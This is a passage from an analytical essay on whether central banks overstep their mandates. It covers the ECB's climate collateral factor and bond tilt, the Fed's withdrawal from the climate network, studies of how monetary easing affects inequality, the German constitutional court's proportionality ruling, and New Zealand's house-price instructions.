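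Neither institution used its results to set capital requirements. Banks meet losses from profits before they touch capital, so a 10% to 15% drag on profits would hurt shareholders without stopping payments or lending. By a resilience standard, losses of that size are worth monitoring but do not threaten the system, though a 30-year average can hide one very bad year.

American regulators took the same route and then abandoned it, although Congress had not changed the law. The Fed joined the network in December 2020 and, according to AFP's *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative* (2025), praised it as a place to exchange ideas about managing climate risk in finance. In October 2023 the Fed and the two other federal bank regulators issued joint principles on climate risk for banks with more than $100bn of assets. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned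 to office, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it had left the network because its work increasingly covered issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* reported a vote of 5–0 with two abstentions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, left four days later, also citing its mandate, according to Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network for Greening the Financial System* (2025). In October 2025 the three regulators also withdrew their principles, saying that existing rules already required banks to manage every material risk.

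The Fed did not say which issues lay outside its mandate. The Associated Press's *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization* (2025) notes that Republicans in Congress had criticised its membership of the network. The timing of its departure raises the suspicion that the governors were responding to the election result rather than following the statute. But the Fed had joined the month after the previous election, so that decision raises the same suspicion.

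Cochrane, who accused the ECB of mission creep, thinks the risk argument is a pretext. In essays and testimony in 2020 and 2021, he argued that banks fail in sudden panics and slumps, while the climate changes over decades and most bank loans fall due much sooner. New technologies have ruined whole industries without causing a banking crisis. In his view, regulators who want to cut off credit to fossil-fuel firms should ask legislators for the power to do it.

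The usual reply is that policy and prices can change quickly even if the climate changes slowly. If a government does little for ten years and then acts in a hurry, investors could reprice thousands of loans and bonds in the same month. Insurers can also withdraw cover at the end of any year, while a mortgage may have 20 years to run. Banks that lend against uninsured buildings are exposed to the losses. WAM's *ECB warns extreme water scarcity could put 24% of euro area output* (2026), a report from the Emirates news agency, quotes ECB figures showing that insurance covers less than a quarter of losses from natural catastrophes in the EU, and under 5% in several member states.

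That is enough to make climate a reasonable subject for a stress test. Whether it needs special rules depends on whether banks and rating agencies already take it into account, and the evidence on this is awkward for the ECB. The Star's *Climate risk rarely leads to ECB collateral downgrade, blog finds* (2025) reports an ECB blog post which found that climate risk affected fewer than 4% of the in-house credit ratings the bank relies on, usually by a single grade. At the major rating agencies, climate-specific downgrades made up only 2% to 7% of rating actions.

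The blog post blamed the low figures on persistent obstacles to putting climate risk into ratings. Cochrane could answer that the raters looked for climate risk and found little. The figures fit either explanation. Loan losses would be better evidence, because if heavy emitters default more often than other firms with the same rating, the ratings understate their risk.

### A climate discount on collateral

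The ECB bears some climate risk directly. It lends to banks against collateral, which it would have to sell if a bank failed to repay, so it lends less than the collateral is worth. The difference is called a haircut. *Climate factors*, by ECB staff members Broeders and Gybas (2026), explains that the ECB calculates haircuts from past prices, which may not reflect a shock that has never happened, such as an abrupt change in climate policy.

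In 2022 the ECB planned to limit the share of high-carbon assets that each bank could pledge, and hoped to do so by the end of 2024. The measure that took effect on 15 June 2026 works differently. Banque de France's *ECB to adapt collateral framework to address climate-related transition risks* (2025) carried the announcement on 29 July 2025. The ECB now makes an extra reduction, called a climate factor, to the value of company bonds. It starts by giving each bond an uncertainty score:

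score = stressor × exposure × √(years to maturity)

One part of a bond's climate score is the stressor, the damage that a transition shock would do to asset values in the firm's sector, which is higher for electricity companies than for software companies. Another is the firm's exposure, which depends on its own emissions, its targets for cutting them and the quality of its climate disclosures. The score also rises with the square root of the bond's maturity, so a nine-year bond scores one and a half times as high as a four-year bond from the same firm. The ECB then converts the scores into factors within a narrow range that its Governing Council chooses. In Broeders and Gybas's example, a bond worth €100 with a 10% haircut used to support a loan of €90, but a climate factor of 0.978 reduces the loan to €88.

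The extra reduction cannot exceed 5%. At that limit, a €100m bond with a 10% haircut would support a loan of €85.5m instead of €90m. If the bank paid half a percentage point more to raise the missing €4.5m elsewhere, pledging the bond would cost it an extra €22,500 a year, about 0.02% of the bond's value. The article *ECB's virtue signalling on climate is better than nothing*, in the trade magazine GlobalCapital, predicted that many people would suspect the ECB of secretly trying to nudge companies toward greener practices, and called such a motive laudable. But a reduction this small gives companies little incentive to change.

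The discount doesn't protect the ECB much either. Company bonds have made up less than 2% of the collateral that banks pledge, according to *Climate-related risks and the future of collateral frameworks* by CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics. Even if all those bonds took the full 5% cut, the total would shrink by 0.1%. In July 2026 the ECB (2026) decided to extend the factor to certain loans to companies, by the end of 2027 at the earliest. CETEx puts such loans at up to 30% of pledged collateral, which would raise the maximum reduction to about 1.6%. The ECB will not publish the factors for individual loans, so outsiders won't be able to check how it treats particular borrowers.

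Some of the climate factor's design suggests that the ECB would have adopted it even with no interest in climate change. The stressor comes from a stress test, and longer bonds take a bigger cut, as a cautious lender would want. But past prices are just as poor a guide to a trade war, or to a technology that wipes out an industry, and the ECB has no special factor for those. The climate factor also covers only transition shocks, not floods and droughts, which can damage a borrower too. It looks like a genuine risk control whose subject the ECB chose partly for other reasons. That is a mild form of mission creep, if it is one at all, because the law clearly lets a lender protect itself.

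The larger worry is that the argument for a climate factor on company bonds could extend to government bonds and to other environmental goals. *The Nature of Sovereign Bonds as Central Bank Collateral* (Abdelli, Jackson and colleagues) argues that a factor limited to company bonds makes no sense as risk management. It proposes that the ECB also apply the factor to government bonds, which are roughly half of eligible collateral and 10% of what banks pledge, and take the protection of biodiversity into account. The paper has a point about consistency, since a lender worried about climate losses has no obvious reason to stop at companies. But haircuts affect what an issuer pays to borrow, as the paper acknowledges, and the ECB would therefore be penalising elected governments for their environmental policies. The ECB has already moved some way beyond climate change, reporting in January 2026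 that its strategy statement now also mentions damage to nature.

### Climate as a cause of inflation

Price stability is the one goal that every inflation-targeting central bank already has, so if climate change moves prices, central banks must study it. *Climate change and monetary policy* (Lane 2026), a presentation by the ECB's chief economist, sets out the main links between the two. Heat and drought raise food prices, and ECB staff now include the weather in their forecasts of food inflation six months ahead. Governments' climate policies raise energy costs.

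In a 2024 study, Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, including ECB economists, compared monthly prices and temperatures around the world to estimate how much a hotter month raises prices over the following year. They estimate that the extreme summer of 2022 added between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points to European food inflation. If food is a fifth of what households buy, an extra 0.7 points on food inflation adds only about 0.14 points to overall inflation, which is well within the usual forecast error.

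Climate damage also cuts output. According to a Kiel Institute estimate that the ECB cited and WAM reported, low water on the Rhine in July 2026 took about 0.2 percentage points off German growth in the third quarter. A drought therefore poses the same problem as a jump in fuel prices. Central banks usually "look through" such a shock, leaving interest rates alone because it will be over before a rate change could take effect.

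Carbon prices are harder to ignore. Suppose a government's carbon price will eventually raise the general price level by 1.5%. If the government introduces it all at once, inflation rises from 2% to 3.5% for a year and then falls back. If it phases the price in over five years, inflation runs at 2.3% throughout. To keep inflation at 2%, the central bank would have to raise interest rates to hold down other prices, and some jobs would be lost. If it accepted 2.3% for five years, unions and firms might come to expect it. Lane showed staff simulations of two ways to meet the EU's 2030 emissions target, a carbon tax alone and a mix of policies. Both hold the ECB's interest rate constant, so they show the size of the problem but not how the bank should respond.

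In a 2022 speech, Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's Executive Board named three kinds of price pressure. Climateflation comes from the damage climate change does, fossilflation from continued dependence on oil and gas, and greenflation from demand for the metals that clean technology needs. She had warned earlier that year that central banks might not be able to look through energy prices that kept rising during the transition. If so, treating climate as a cause of inflation will sometimes mean higher interest rates. Higher rates hurt wind and solar farms, whose owners have to borrow to pay most of the cost at the start, so concern about inflation may not make monetary policy greener.

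A more ambitious version of the argument holds that a central bank should help cut emissions now to prevent climate inflation later. It has the same flaw as the claim that buying the bonds of firms with apprentices would eventually lower inflation, and the numbers are even less favourable. The EU produces about 6% of the world's emissions, and the ECB can influence only a small part of those by choosing which bonds to buy. Today's emissions also have very little effect on temperatures over the next ten years. Slightly lower temperatures in 2060 would not help a bank meet its inflation target over the next two or three years.

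### Climate as a government policy to support

Many central banks have a duty to support the government's policies, and most governments have a climate policy. *Central bank mandates, sustainability objectives and the promotion of green finance* (Dikau and Volz, 2021) examines the mandates of 135 central banks, using the International Monetary Fund's database of central bank laws. Of these, 12%, or about 16, had an explicit sustainability goal. Another 40%, or about 54, had to support their governments' policy priorities, which in most cases included sustainability. Dikau and Volz conclude that all 135 should take account of climate risk because it can affect their traditional tasks, but that conclusion rests on the risk and inflation arguments. The count alone does not support going beyond that at central banks whose laws contain neither provision, such as the Fed.

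Jerome Powell accepted this as Fed chair. At a conference on central bank independence in Stockholm in January 2023, he said that the Fed was not, and would not be, a "climate policymaker" unless Congress passed a law making it one. Schnabel argued at the same conference that the ECB should do more to make its bond holdings greener. The two central banks had different mandates, and each speaker's position was a fair reading of their own bank's mandate.

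The ECB's case begins with its secondary objective. EU treaties also require the Union's policies to take account of environmental protection, as the ECB has stressed (The GRC Report, *ECB Weaves Climate & Nature Risks Deeper Into Monetary Policy & Supervision*). In 2021 EU legislators made climate neutrality by 2050 a legal obligation, and that July the ECB (2021) published an action plan covering economic models, statistics, disclosure, collateral and bond purchases. In it, the ECB said that governments and parliaments had the primary responsibility for climate change, and defended its own part mainly by pointing to inflation, the risks on its balance sheet and its treaty obligations.

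A year later the ECB (2022) went further and announced that it would tilt its company bonds toward issuers with better climate records, measured by their emissions, their targets for cutting them and the quality of their disclosure. The total amount of bonds would still depend only on the inflation target. When a bond matured, the ECB reinvested more of the money in greener companies and less in others. Its stated aims were to reduce financial risk and to support the green transition, in line with its secondary objective.

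The tilt ran from October 2022 until the purchases finished at the end of 2024, according to *Climate Aspects of Monetary Policy Implementation* from Banka Slovenije, Slovenia's central bank. ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio* reported that the portfolio's carbon intensity, or emissions per euro of company revenue, fell by 38% between 2021 and 2024. The tilt probably caused only part of that fall, because companies were cutting emissions anyway and inflation lowers carbon intensity even when emissions don't change. If prices rise by 20% and a firm sells and emits the same amount as before, its carbon intensity falls by 17%. The ECB began publishing inflation-adjusted figures in 2026 for this reason.

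The bank also adopted a target of cutting the portfolio's emissions intensity by an average of 7% a year, which would halve it in about ten years. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) said that it was on track, but that it could no longer tilt its reinvestments because the portfolio was running off, so further progress would depend on the companies. It has therefore kept a target for which it no longer has a tool, which is one target too many under Tinbergen's rule. Whether the ECB meets the target will be almost no evidence of how well its officials have done their job.

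Britain took the same route with clearer political authority. In March 2021 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, changed the remit of the Bank of England's rate-setters so that the economic policy they had to support included the transition to net zero emissions. The Bank held about £20bn of company bonds at the time. That November it set out a plan to steer reinvestment toward companies with better climate records and cut the portfolio's carbon intensity by 25% by 2025. But in February 2022, with inflation rising, the rate-setters decided to sell all the bonds, and the sales were complete by mid-2023. As Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt gave climate less prominence in his 2023 letters to the Bank, and Rachel Reeves restored its prominence in 2024.

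In both places the climate measure ended when inflation required the central bank to stop buying bonds, as a ranked mandate requires. This is reassuring for anyone worried that climate goals would weaken the fight against inflation. But it also shows that bond purchases are a poor way to finance a transition lasting 30 years, because a central bank buys bonds when the economy is weak and stops when it recovers.

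The ECB's hardest problem is still that nobody chose climate for it from among the EU's policies. Its defenders can reasonably answer that legislators singled climate out by writing a date and a target into law, which they have not done for apprenticeships. But the EU's priorities have since come to include defence, and arms makers use a great deal of steel, which is carbon-intensive to produce. If the ECB supported both policies, it would have to decide how much carbon to accept in exchange for more weapons. If it supported only climate policy, it would still be choosing between the EU's priorities. Some scholars want the European Parliament to give the ECB guidance, and the case for doing so is strong here.

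### What a neutral portfolio would look like

When the ECB began buying company bonds in 2016, it followed a principle called market neutrality, partly because of the treaty's wording on free competition. It bought bonds roughly in proportion to the amounts that eligible companies had issued, to lower borrowing costs in general without favouring any company over another. Jens Weidmann, who led Germany's central bank until 2021, defended the principle against plans to favour green bonds. He argued that correcting market distortions was a job for governments, which can tax and legislate and are accountable to voters. He thought the ECB could still take some climate measures, such as refusing bonds from companies that did not disclose their climate risks.

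Critics replied that the ECB's purchases were never neutral. Bond purchases help companies that issue bonds more directly than those that borrow from banks or sell shares. In a hypothetical economy with 100 units of capital, carbon-heavy industries might own 20 units and finance half of them with bonds, while other industries own 80 and finance a tenth of them with bonds. The carbon-heavy industries would then have issued 10 units of bonds and the others 8, so a central bank that bought bonds in proportion to the amounts issued would put 56% of its money into industries that own 20% of the capital. The economists Melina Papoutsi, Monika Piazzesi and Martin Schneider found that the ECB's actual holdings leaned toward high-emission industries compared with the economy as a whole.

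So both sides can claim to be neutral, because they compare the portfolio with different benchmarks. Weidmann used the bond market, whose composition anyone can look up. The critics use the whole economy, which is closer to what people mean by fairness, but a central bank would have to estimate it, and a bank that can buy only bonds cannot match it well.

Schnabel, by contrast, argued that even a portfolio that matched the whole economy would be distorted, because prices do not include the harm that emissions do to others, which economists call an externality. She proposed to "replace the market neutrality principle by a market efficiency principle", as quoted in an account of the ECB's 2021 plan by Natixis, a French bank. She could cite the treaty, because the clause that mentions free competition also refers to an efficient allocation of resources. In 2020 Mariana Mazzucato, an economist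 at University College London, and her colleagues went further, arguing that central banks shape markets whatever they do, and so should deliberately shape them, alongside governments, toward a green economy.

Schnabel is right that market prices leave out externalities, but climate damage is only one of many. Firms train too few apprentices, for example, because some of those they train will leave for a rival, so an ECB committed to market efficiency would have as good a reason to favour the bonds of firms that train. To apply the principle, the bank also needs to know how large the unpriced harm is. The EU already prices part of that harm by making power stations and heavy industry buy permits for their emissions and limiting the total number of permits. If cheaper credit persuades a power company to emit less, the company needs fewer permits and can sell the rest, so total emissions fall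 by much less than its own. Legislators who think the permit price is too low can issue fewer permits.

Mazzucato's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by having governments set the direction. The central bank loses some independence, however, because a bank that shapes markets alongside a government has to agree with it about which industries should grow. China's central bank has offered banks cheap funding for low-carbon loans since 2021, and this has caused no dispute over its mandate because it is not independent.

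### Where the tests disagree

The tests from earlier sections can now be put to each route.

| Test | Risk to banks | Cause of inflation | Government policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the legislature supply the goal? | Yes | Yes | Yes in Britain, through the minister's letter; disputed for the ECB; no for the Fed |
| Would the bank do the same if it had no interest in climate? | Yes for stress tests, less clearly for the collateral discount | Yes for forecasts and interest rates | No |
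| Can outsiders check the result? | Mostly after losses occur | Monthly for inflation, but not for climate's share of it | For the portfolio's emissions, but not for the effect on the economy |
| Does the bank favour some firms over others? | A little, through collateral | No | Yes, on purpose |

The inflation route fits a central bank's mandate most easily but changes least, because it improves the bank's forecasts and leaves it with the same interest rate decisions to make. The measures that campaigners wanted most, such as tilted purchases, depend on the duty to support government policy. The ECB's other reason for the tilt, financial risk, could not have justified it alone. A bank concerned only with losses would have looked for the cheapest way to avoid them, perhaps by buying shorter-dated bonds or fewer company bonds, and would have had no reason to want companies to cut their emissions.

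The tests give conflicting results for the government policy route. On the strict definition, the Bank of England's tilt was not mission creep, because it followed the Chancellor's letter. But it fails Tucker's condition that the public's preferences be stable, since three Chancellors each gave climate a different weight between 2021 and 2024. The ECB's climate goal has been in EU law since 2021 and does not change with each finance minister, but no elected body decided that the ECB should pursue it with bond purchases. Tucker's view that environmental policy belongs with politicians is right for both tilts, because officials had to decide which companies deserved cheaper credit. The sums were small, though, and the decisions did little harm.

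The collateral discount is the measure still in force, so the ECB's defence of it matters most. The bank could settle much of the doubt by publishing the loss it expects each percentage point of discount to prevent. It could also say which other shocks it has considered and why none needs a factor of its own. If it can do neither, critics will have reason to conclude that it is pursuing climate policy by the route where it is least likely to face a vote.

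## Inequality, race and house prices: side effect or goal

Unlike climate change, inequality depends partly on what a central bank itself does, so central bankers find it harder to call it somebody else's business. Their critics often merge three separate claims: that monetary policy affects inequality, that a central bank should measure and report the effect, and that it should aim to reduce inequality. Anyone can accept one of these without the next, for example by holding that a central bank should report its effect on inequality but not aim to reduce it.

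### What easy money did for rich and poor

When a central bank cuts interest rates or buys bonds, borrowers pay less interest and savers earn less. House and share prices rise, which benefits their owners. Firms also keep more workers, and those who would otherwise have lost their jobs tend to be young or less educated. A study of only one of these effects can easily mislead.

In *The distributional impact of monetary policy easing in the UK*, a study for the Bank of England, Bank employees Bunn, Pugh and Yeates (2018) tried to estimate the combined effects of easing on households. They used a survey that followed the same British households from 2006 to 2014, and calculated how each would have fared if the Bank had kept interest rates at their end-2007 level and bought no bonds. (The Bank actually cut its rate to 0.5% and bought £375bn of assets.) The survey recorded each household's debts,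 savings, home and pension, but nobody knows whose jobs the Bank saved. The researchers therefore picked some workers at random to treat as unemployed, with young and less educated workers more likely to be picked.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same amount and 1 when one household has everything. For income it was 0.360 in 2012–14, and they estimated that it would have been 0.362 without the easing. For wealth it was 0.612, compared with an estimated 0.630 without the easing. By these estimates, the Bank slightly reduced both kinds of inequality.

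In pounds, however, the richest tenth of households gained about £350,000 each in wealth and the poorest tenth about £3,000. Both results can be true, because the Gini coefficient depends on proportions. If one household's wealth rises from £5,000 to £8,000 and another's from £1m to £1.35m, the richer household goes from having 200 times as much wealth as the poorer one to 169 times as much, while the gap between them grows by £347,000.

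Much of that wealth did not make anyone better off. Lower interest rates raise the paper value of a pension of £10,000 a year, but it still pays £10,000 a year. Homeowners can spend a rise in the value of their house only by moving or borrowing, and young people have to pay more for the houses they hope to buy. The easing left 24% of households at least £500 worse off counting only income and financial assets, but 4% when houses and pensions are included. Those most likely to lose were retired tenants with savings in the bank and few other assets.

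These estimates depend on earlier figures, which a former Governor had used, for how much the easing had helped the economy. *Fifty Shades of QE* compared studies of asset purchases and found that central bank staff reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and that staff who reported larger effects on output had better careers. If the Bank's figures are too high, Bunn and colleagues have overstated the number of jobs saved, and therefore the gains of younger and poorer households. Their study also covers only the first £375bn of asset purchases, less than half of what the Bank eventually held.

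*Unconventional Monetary Policies and Inequality* (Lee, 2025), by an economist at the New York Fed, uses a model of the US economy with rich and poor households to estimate what would have happened from 2009 to 2015 without the Fed's asset purchases and its promises to keep rates low. In the model, unemployment would have been 1.4 percentage points higher on average. The policies benefited the average household as much as 0.27% more consumption for life would have. Households at the bottom and the top gained about 0.3%, and those in the middle 0.26%. The effect on income inequality depended on the measure. The richest tenth's share of income rose by 0.17 percentage points, but the Gini coefficient fell by 0.04 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

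Lee also found that ordinary rate cuts, had they been possible, would have helped the economy about as much but spread the gains somewhat less evenly, because cheaper borrowing especially benefits banks. Three other teams have compared the tools or measured their effects: Bügel, Hidalgo and Luetticke (2024), in *Unconventional but Different After All*; Franconi and Rella (2025), in *Monetary policy and the wealth distribution*; and Lenza and Slacalek (2018) at the ECB.

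| Study | Place | Interest rate cuts | Asset purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn and colleagues | Britain | Little effect on inequality | Little effect on inequality |
| Lee | United States | Gains somewhat less even than from purchases and promises of low rates | Income Gini slightly down, top tenth's share up (with promises of low rates) |
| Bügel and colleagues | United States | Wealth inequality falls | Wealth inequality rises |
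| Franconi and Rella | United States | Wealth inequality falls, then rises | Wealth inequality rises for a while |
| Lenza and Slacalek | Euro area | – | Income inequality falls, wealth inequality barely changes |

The disagreement is mostly about wealth, and it arises because the effect on wealth inequality depends on whether house prices or share prices rise more. Houses matter most to households in the middle and at the bottom, while the rich own most of the shares.

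The effects are also small next to those of taxes and benefits. *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (Haber, Klaver and Wöhrmüller, 2026), a study from the Dutch central bank, uses a model of the euro area. In the model, a surprise rate cut of 0.35 percentage points raised the income Gini coefficient by about 0.01, because a jump in share prices counts as income. Within three months the coefficient had fallen below its usual level. Taxes and benefits permanently lower it by about 0.15. But the model leaves out housing, household debt and asset purchases, so it cannot settle the argument about those purchases.

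In the United States, low interest rates may narrow the racial gap in employment but widen the gap in wealth. *Central Banking Research Is Increasingly Directed to Environment, Inequality, Gender, and Race* (Șimandan and Păun, 2026) cites work by Alina Bartscher and colleagues suggesting that easing helps non-white people find work, but that white households, who own more shares and houses, often gain more.

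### The German court's demand for a weighing

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told the ECB to show that it had weighed effects like these. The case concerned a programme through which the ECB and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public bonds since 2015. EU law gives the ECB monetary policy and leaves economic policy mainly to the member states. In *Weiss*, the EU's highest court had accepted the programme as monetary policy chiefly because of its objective. The German judges objected that this approach would let the ECB do almost anything to the economy as long as it named an inflation goal.

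Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that *Weiss* did not bind it. It asked whether the programme's benefit for price stability was in proportion to its effects on savers, tenants, homeowners, pension schemes, public borrowing and firms that only cheap credit kept alive. The judges could not find a good answer in the ECB's decisions, though the ECB might have had one. Unless the ECB produced one within three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop buying bonds under the programme.

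The ECB answers to the EU's courts, not to national ones, so it avoided replying to the judges directly. Its Governing Council discussed the programme's benefits and side effects in June, published a summary, and let the Bundesbank pass internal papers to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag, the lower house, voted by a large majority that this met the court's demand, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases. In April 2021 the judges rejected a request to order further action. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany for defying the EU's highest court, but dropped them that December after the German government formally accepted the primacy of EU law.

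The ruling did not reduce the purchases, but it influenced how the ECB explains itself. In its 2021 strategy the ECB committed to considering the proportionality and side effects of its decisions. Haber and colleagues think this assessment should include effects on income and wealth. They argue that including them does not widen the mandate, and that governments should deal with inequality through taxes and spending.

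It is right to count a programme's side effects, but weighing them against its benefits is harder. Suppose a programme would move inflation 0.2 points closer to its target and cost savers €10bn in interest. Officials cannot use a model to settle whether that is a fair exchange, because the answer depends on how much savers matter compared with everyone who benefits from stable prices. The German judges wanted to keep the ECB out of economic policy, but their remedy, taken literally, would have its officials make more economic policy decisions. It would be safer to ask the ECB to check whether another tool could do the same job with less harm.

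A fair assessment also has to include people who do not know they benefited. Savers can see their losses on a bank statement, but a worker who would have been laid off without the purchases cannot know this. When Bunn and colleagues counted only interest, about a third of British households had lost £500 or more, but the proportion fell once they included jobs and share prices. The German judges' list was mostly people and institutions with visible complaints.

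Who measures these effects also matters. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the British Treasury said it does not comment on the conduct or effectiveness of monetary policy, and referred the questioner to the 2018 study for the effects on different households. An elected government was thus relying on the Bank's own staff to assess the Bank. A national audit office or parliamentary research service could publish the estimates instead, and would have no reason to make the policy look good.

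### What a count of research papers can show

Central banks need research to measure the effects of their policies, but some critics treat that research as evidence of mission creep. An article from the Civitas Institute says the most visible symptom of the Fed's drift is its growing body of research and advocacy on climate change, racial equity and gender gaps.

To measure the trend, Șimandan and Păun searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for works with "central bank" or "monetary policy" in the title or keywords, together with terms such as "inequality", "climate", "gender" or "racial". After removing false matches, such as papers on variational inequality, a mathematical tool, they had 1,308 documents. Of these, 819 dealt with the environment, 414 with inequality, 80 with gender and 43 with race or inclusion, and some dealt with more than one of these topics.

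These documents made up 5.5% of all research on central banking since 2000 and 12.7% in 2025. The number published each year rose from 12 in 2007 to 273 in 2025, while research on central banking as a whole grew about fourfold. Most of the increase came from documents on the environment, which made up 8.1% of the field in 2025, compared with 3.6% for those on inequality. The two leading journals of monetary economics published only 27 such articles in total, with no more than six in any year.

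The growth is real, but it is weak evidence of what central banks do, because Șimandan and Păun counted research about central banks, whoever wrote it. Of the 1,308 documents, 205 (15.7%) had an author at a central bank or an institution such as the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. In 2025 the share was 16.8%, or about 46 papers from all these institutions together. Șimandan and Păun point out that the count also includes studies that oppose a wider role.

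Under the strict definition, mission creep means that an agency used its powers to pursue a new goal. Estimating who gains from bond purchases would not meet that definition even if central banks had written every paper, because the research exercises no power over anyone. The German judges faulted the ECB for having too little such research on record, and Bunn and colleagues concluded that the effect was small, which gives little reason to adopt a new mission.

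Research can still be an early warning of mission creep. It takes up skilled staff's time, and a bank that employs specialists in a subject will find it easier to act on that subject later. A survey in *Fifty Shades of QE* also found that bank managers were substantially involved in producing research, so the topics may partly reflect what managers want. Șimandan and Păun found few keywords on legitimacy or on costs and benefits in their documents. Keywords are a crude guide to a paper's content, but the gap deserves a closer look. A better test of creep would be whether a central bank's decisions changed after the research appeared, and whether it gave the new subject as a reason.

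### Inequality as a goal

In 2020, alongside its new concern with "shortfalls" of employment, the Fed described maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal". The phrase could have meant that the Fed was looking at more data to judge the goal Congress had set. Firms often hire workers from disadvantaged groups last and dismiss them first, so high unemployment among them may show that the economy has room to grow. The phrase could also have meant that the Fed wanted to narrow the gap between groups.

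The second reading would conflict with price stability. Suppose that when overall unemployment falls by one point, unemployment in a disadvantaged group falls by two. To bring that group's rate down from 8% to 4%, the Fed would have to push overall unemployment two points below its lowest sustainable level. In the commitment argument, this is a positive *k*, which leads to higher inflation and no lasting gain for either group.

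The Fed's conduct fits the first reading better. It reaffirmed the phrase in January 2022 and again in January 2023, but between March 2022 and July 2023 it raised interest rates by 5.25 percentage points to fight inflation. Critics say it started too late, and some blame the 2020 strategy, although it is hard to separate the effect of the word "inclusive" from that of the strategy's other changes. Unemployment among Black Americans fell below 5% for the first time on record in April 2023, more than a year after the increases began, because the labour market as a whole was strong.

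In its August 2025 strategy, still under Powell, the Fed dropped both the phrase and the word "shortfalls". Under the new text, lasting maximum employment fosters broad-based economic opportunities, so the wider benefit is now a result of reaching the goal rather than part of its description. Warsh had been sceptical of the old phrase, according to Wong and Woods. At his first press conference as chair, in June 2026, he also rejected the idea that the Fed might have to tolerate higher inflation to put more people to work. If he is right, the Fed never has to choose between its two main goals. But Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, told Wong and Woods that nobody had heard how he would define maximum employment, or what he would want the Fed to do if the labour market weakened. The Fed has now interpreted the same statute in three ways within six years.

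In August 2020 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Maxine Waters and others proposed the Federal Reserve Racial and Economic Equity Act, which would have required the Fed to carry out all its duties in a way that helped eliminate racial gaps in employment, income, wealth and access to affordable credit. The House of Representatives passed a version in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, but the Senate never did.

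If the bill had become law, the Fed could have pursued racial equity without mission creep, but its mandate would have been very difficult to carry out. If low interest rates narrow the gap in employment and widen the gap in wealth, officials would have had to decide which gap mattered more, because the bill did not rank them. The bill's failure also weakens any argument that existing law already covers the goal, since its sponsors saw a need to add it. Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, made a more modest claim in 2020 when he wrote that the Fed could reduce racial inequities first of all by fulfilling its existing mission. Șimandan and Păun quote him as an example of how almost any social aim can fit under a stable economy, but his statement itself describes reduced inequity as a welcome side effect of that mission.

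Another argument is that lower inequality would help a central bank meet its existing goals. Agustín Carstens argued in 2021, when he led the Bank for International Settlements, a forum for central banks, that rich households change their spending less when interest rates change, so monetary policy works less well where wealth is concentrated. This argument has the same fault as the case for apprenticeship bonds, and the bank has a simpler remedy. If inequality makes changes in its interest rate 20% less effective, it can move the rate by 1.25 points instead of 1.

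New Zealand's government gave its central bank instructions about house prices without making them a goal of interest rate policy. In February 2021, after house prices had risen by about 20% in a year, finance minister Grant Robertson issued two instructions. When regulating banks, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had to have regard to the government's policy of supporting more sustainable house prices, partly by discouraging landlords from outbidding first-time buyers. When setting interest rates, it only had to assess and report how its decisions affected that policy, and its goals were still price stability and maximum employment.

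The New Zealand dollar rose on the news because investors now expected higher interest rates. A duty to report can therefore affect expectations if people suspect that it is really a goal. The Bank made landlords put down larger deposits that year, and from October 2021 it raised its interest rate from 0.25% to 5.5%. House prices fell by more than 15% from their peak. The fall is not evidence that the instruction worked, because inflation had passed 7% and the Bank would have raised rates anyway.

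The minister did not need a vote in Parliament to bring in house prices, but Parliament had to pass legislation to add employment to the Bank's mandate and to remove it in 2023.

### Two tools that work equally well

A side effect is hardest to tell from a goal when a central bank can help the poor without compromising its main objective. Bunn and colleagues came close to this case when they compared rate cuts and asset purchases, each scaled to add 1% a year to output. Rate cuts did more for younger households, which pay interest on their debts, and took more from older savers. Asset purchases did more for people who own shares.

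Suppose inflation is 1% and the target is 2%. The bank's staff expect that either a rate cut or bond purchases would close the gap in two years. The rate cut would raise the incomes of the poorest fifth of households by £200 a year, and the purchases would raise them by £50. The bank cuts its rate and gives the extra £150 as its reason.

Without any concern for the poor, this bank would have had no reason to prefer either tool, so the rule for old tools and new ends applies. It had to choose somehow, and its choice did not make inflation worse. Still, a bank that uses inequality to choose between equally effective tools has given itself a secondary objective. The Bank of England or the ECB could point to its duty to support government policy, if that policy includes reducing poverty. The Fed has no such duty, so its choice would be a small and harmless kind of mission creep.

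Suppose that the purchases would close the gap in 18 months and the rate cut would take 24 months. If the bank still cuts its rate for the sake of the £150, it accepts six more months of missing its inflation target in order to help the poor. Reducing inequality has then become a goal that the bank trades against price stability, which even a ranked mandate with a secondary objective forbids. A legislature can therefore ask the bank how much inflation control it would give up for a fairer result, and any amount above zero means that the bank is doing more than breaking ties between equally effective policies.

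Officials seldom know whether two tools are equally effective. If the staff think each would raise inflation by one point, give or take 0.3, the real effects could differ by up to 0.6 points. Officials who care about inequality could in good faith call the tools equal and pick the weaker one. The bank can limit this by publishing its estimates for both tools before it chooses, so that outsiders can see how often it settles supposed ties in favour of the same side.

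"The poor" is also too broad a category for choosing between policies. When interest rates fall by one point, a retired tenant with £20,000 in the bank loses £200 a year, while a young worker who keeps a job because of the cut gains thousands, and both may belong to the poorest fifth. In a democracy, a minister should decide whether the tenant's loss counts for less. But a minister cannot settle which study is right. To reduce inequality, officials would cut interest rates if they believed Bügel and colleagues, and buy bonds if they believed Lee.

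Central banks mostly avoid the problem by using their tools in a fixed order, changing interest rates first and buying bonds when rates can fall no further. This is cruder than choosing the tool with the least harmful distributional effects each time, but the order does not depend on the latest estimate of who gains, and outsiders can see when a bank departs from it and ask why.

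## Does a narrow mandate secure legitimacy? Objections and evidence

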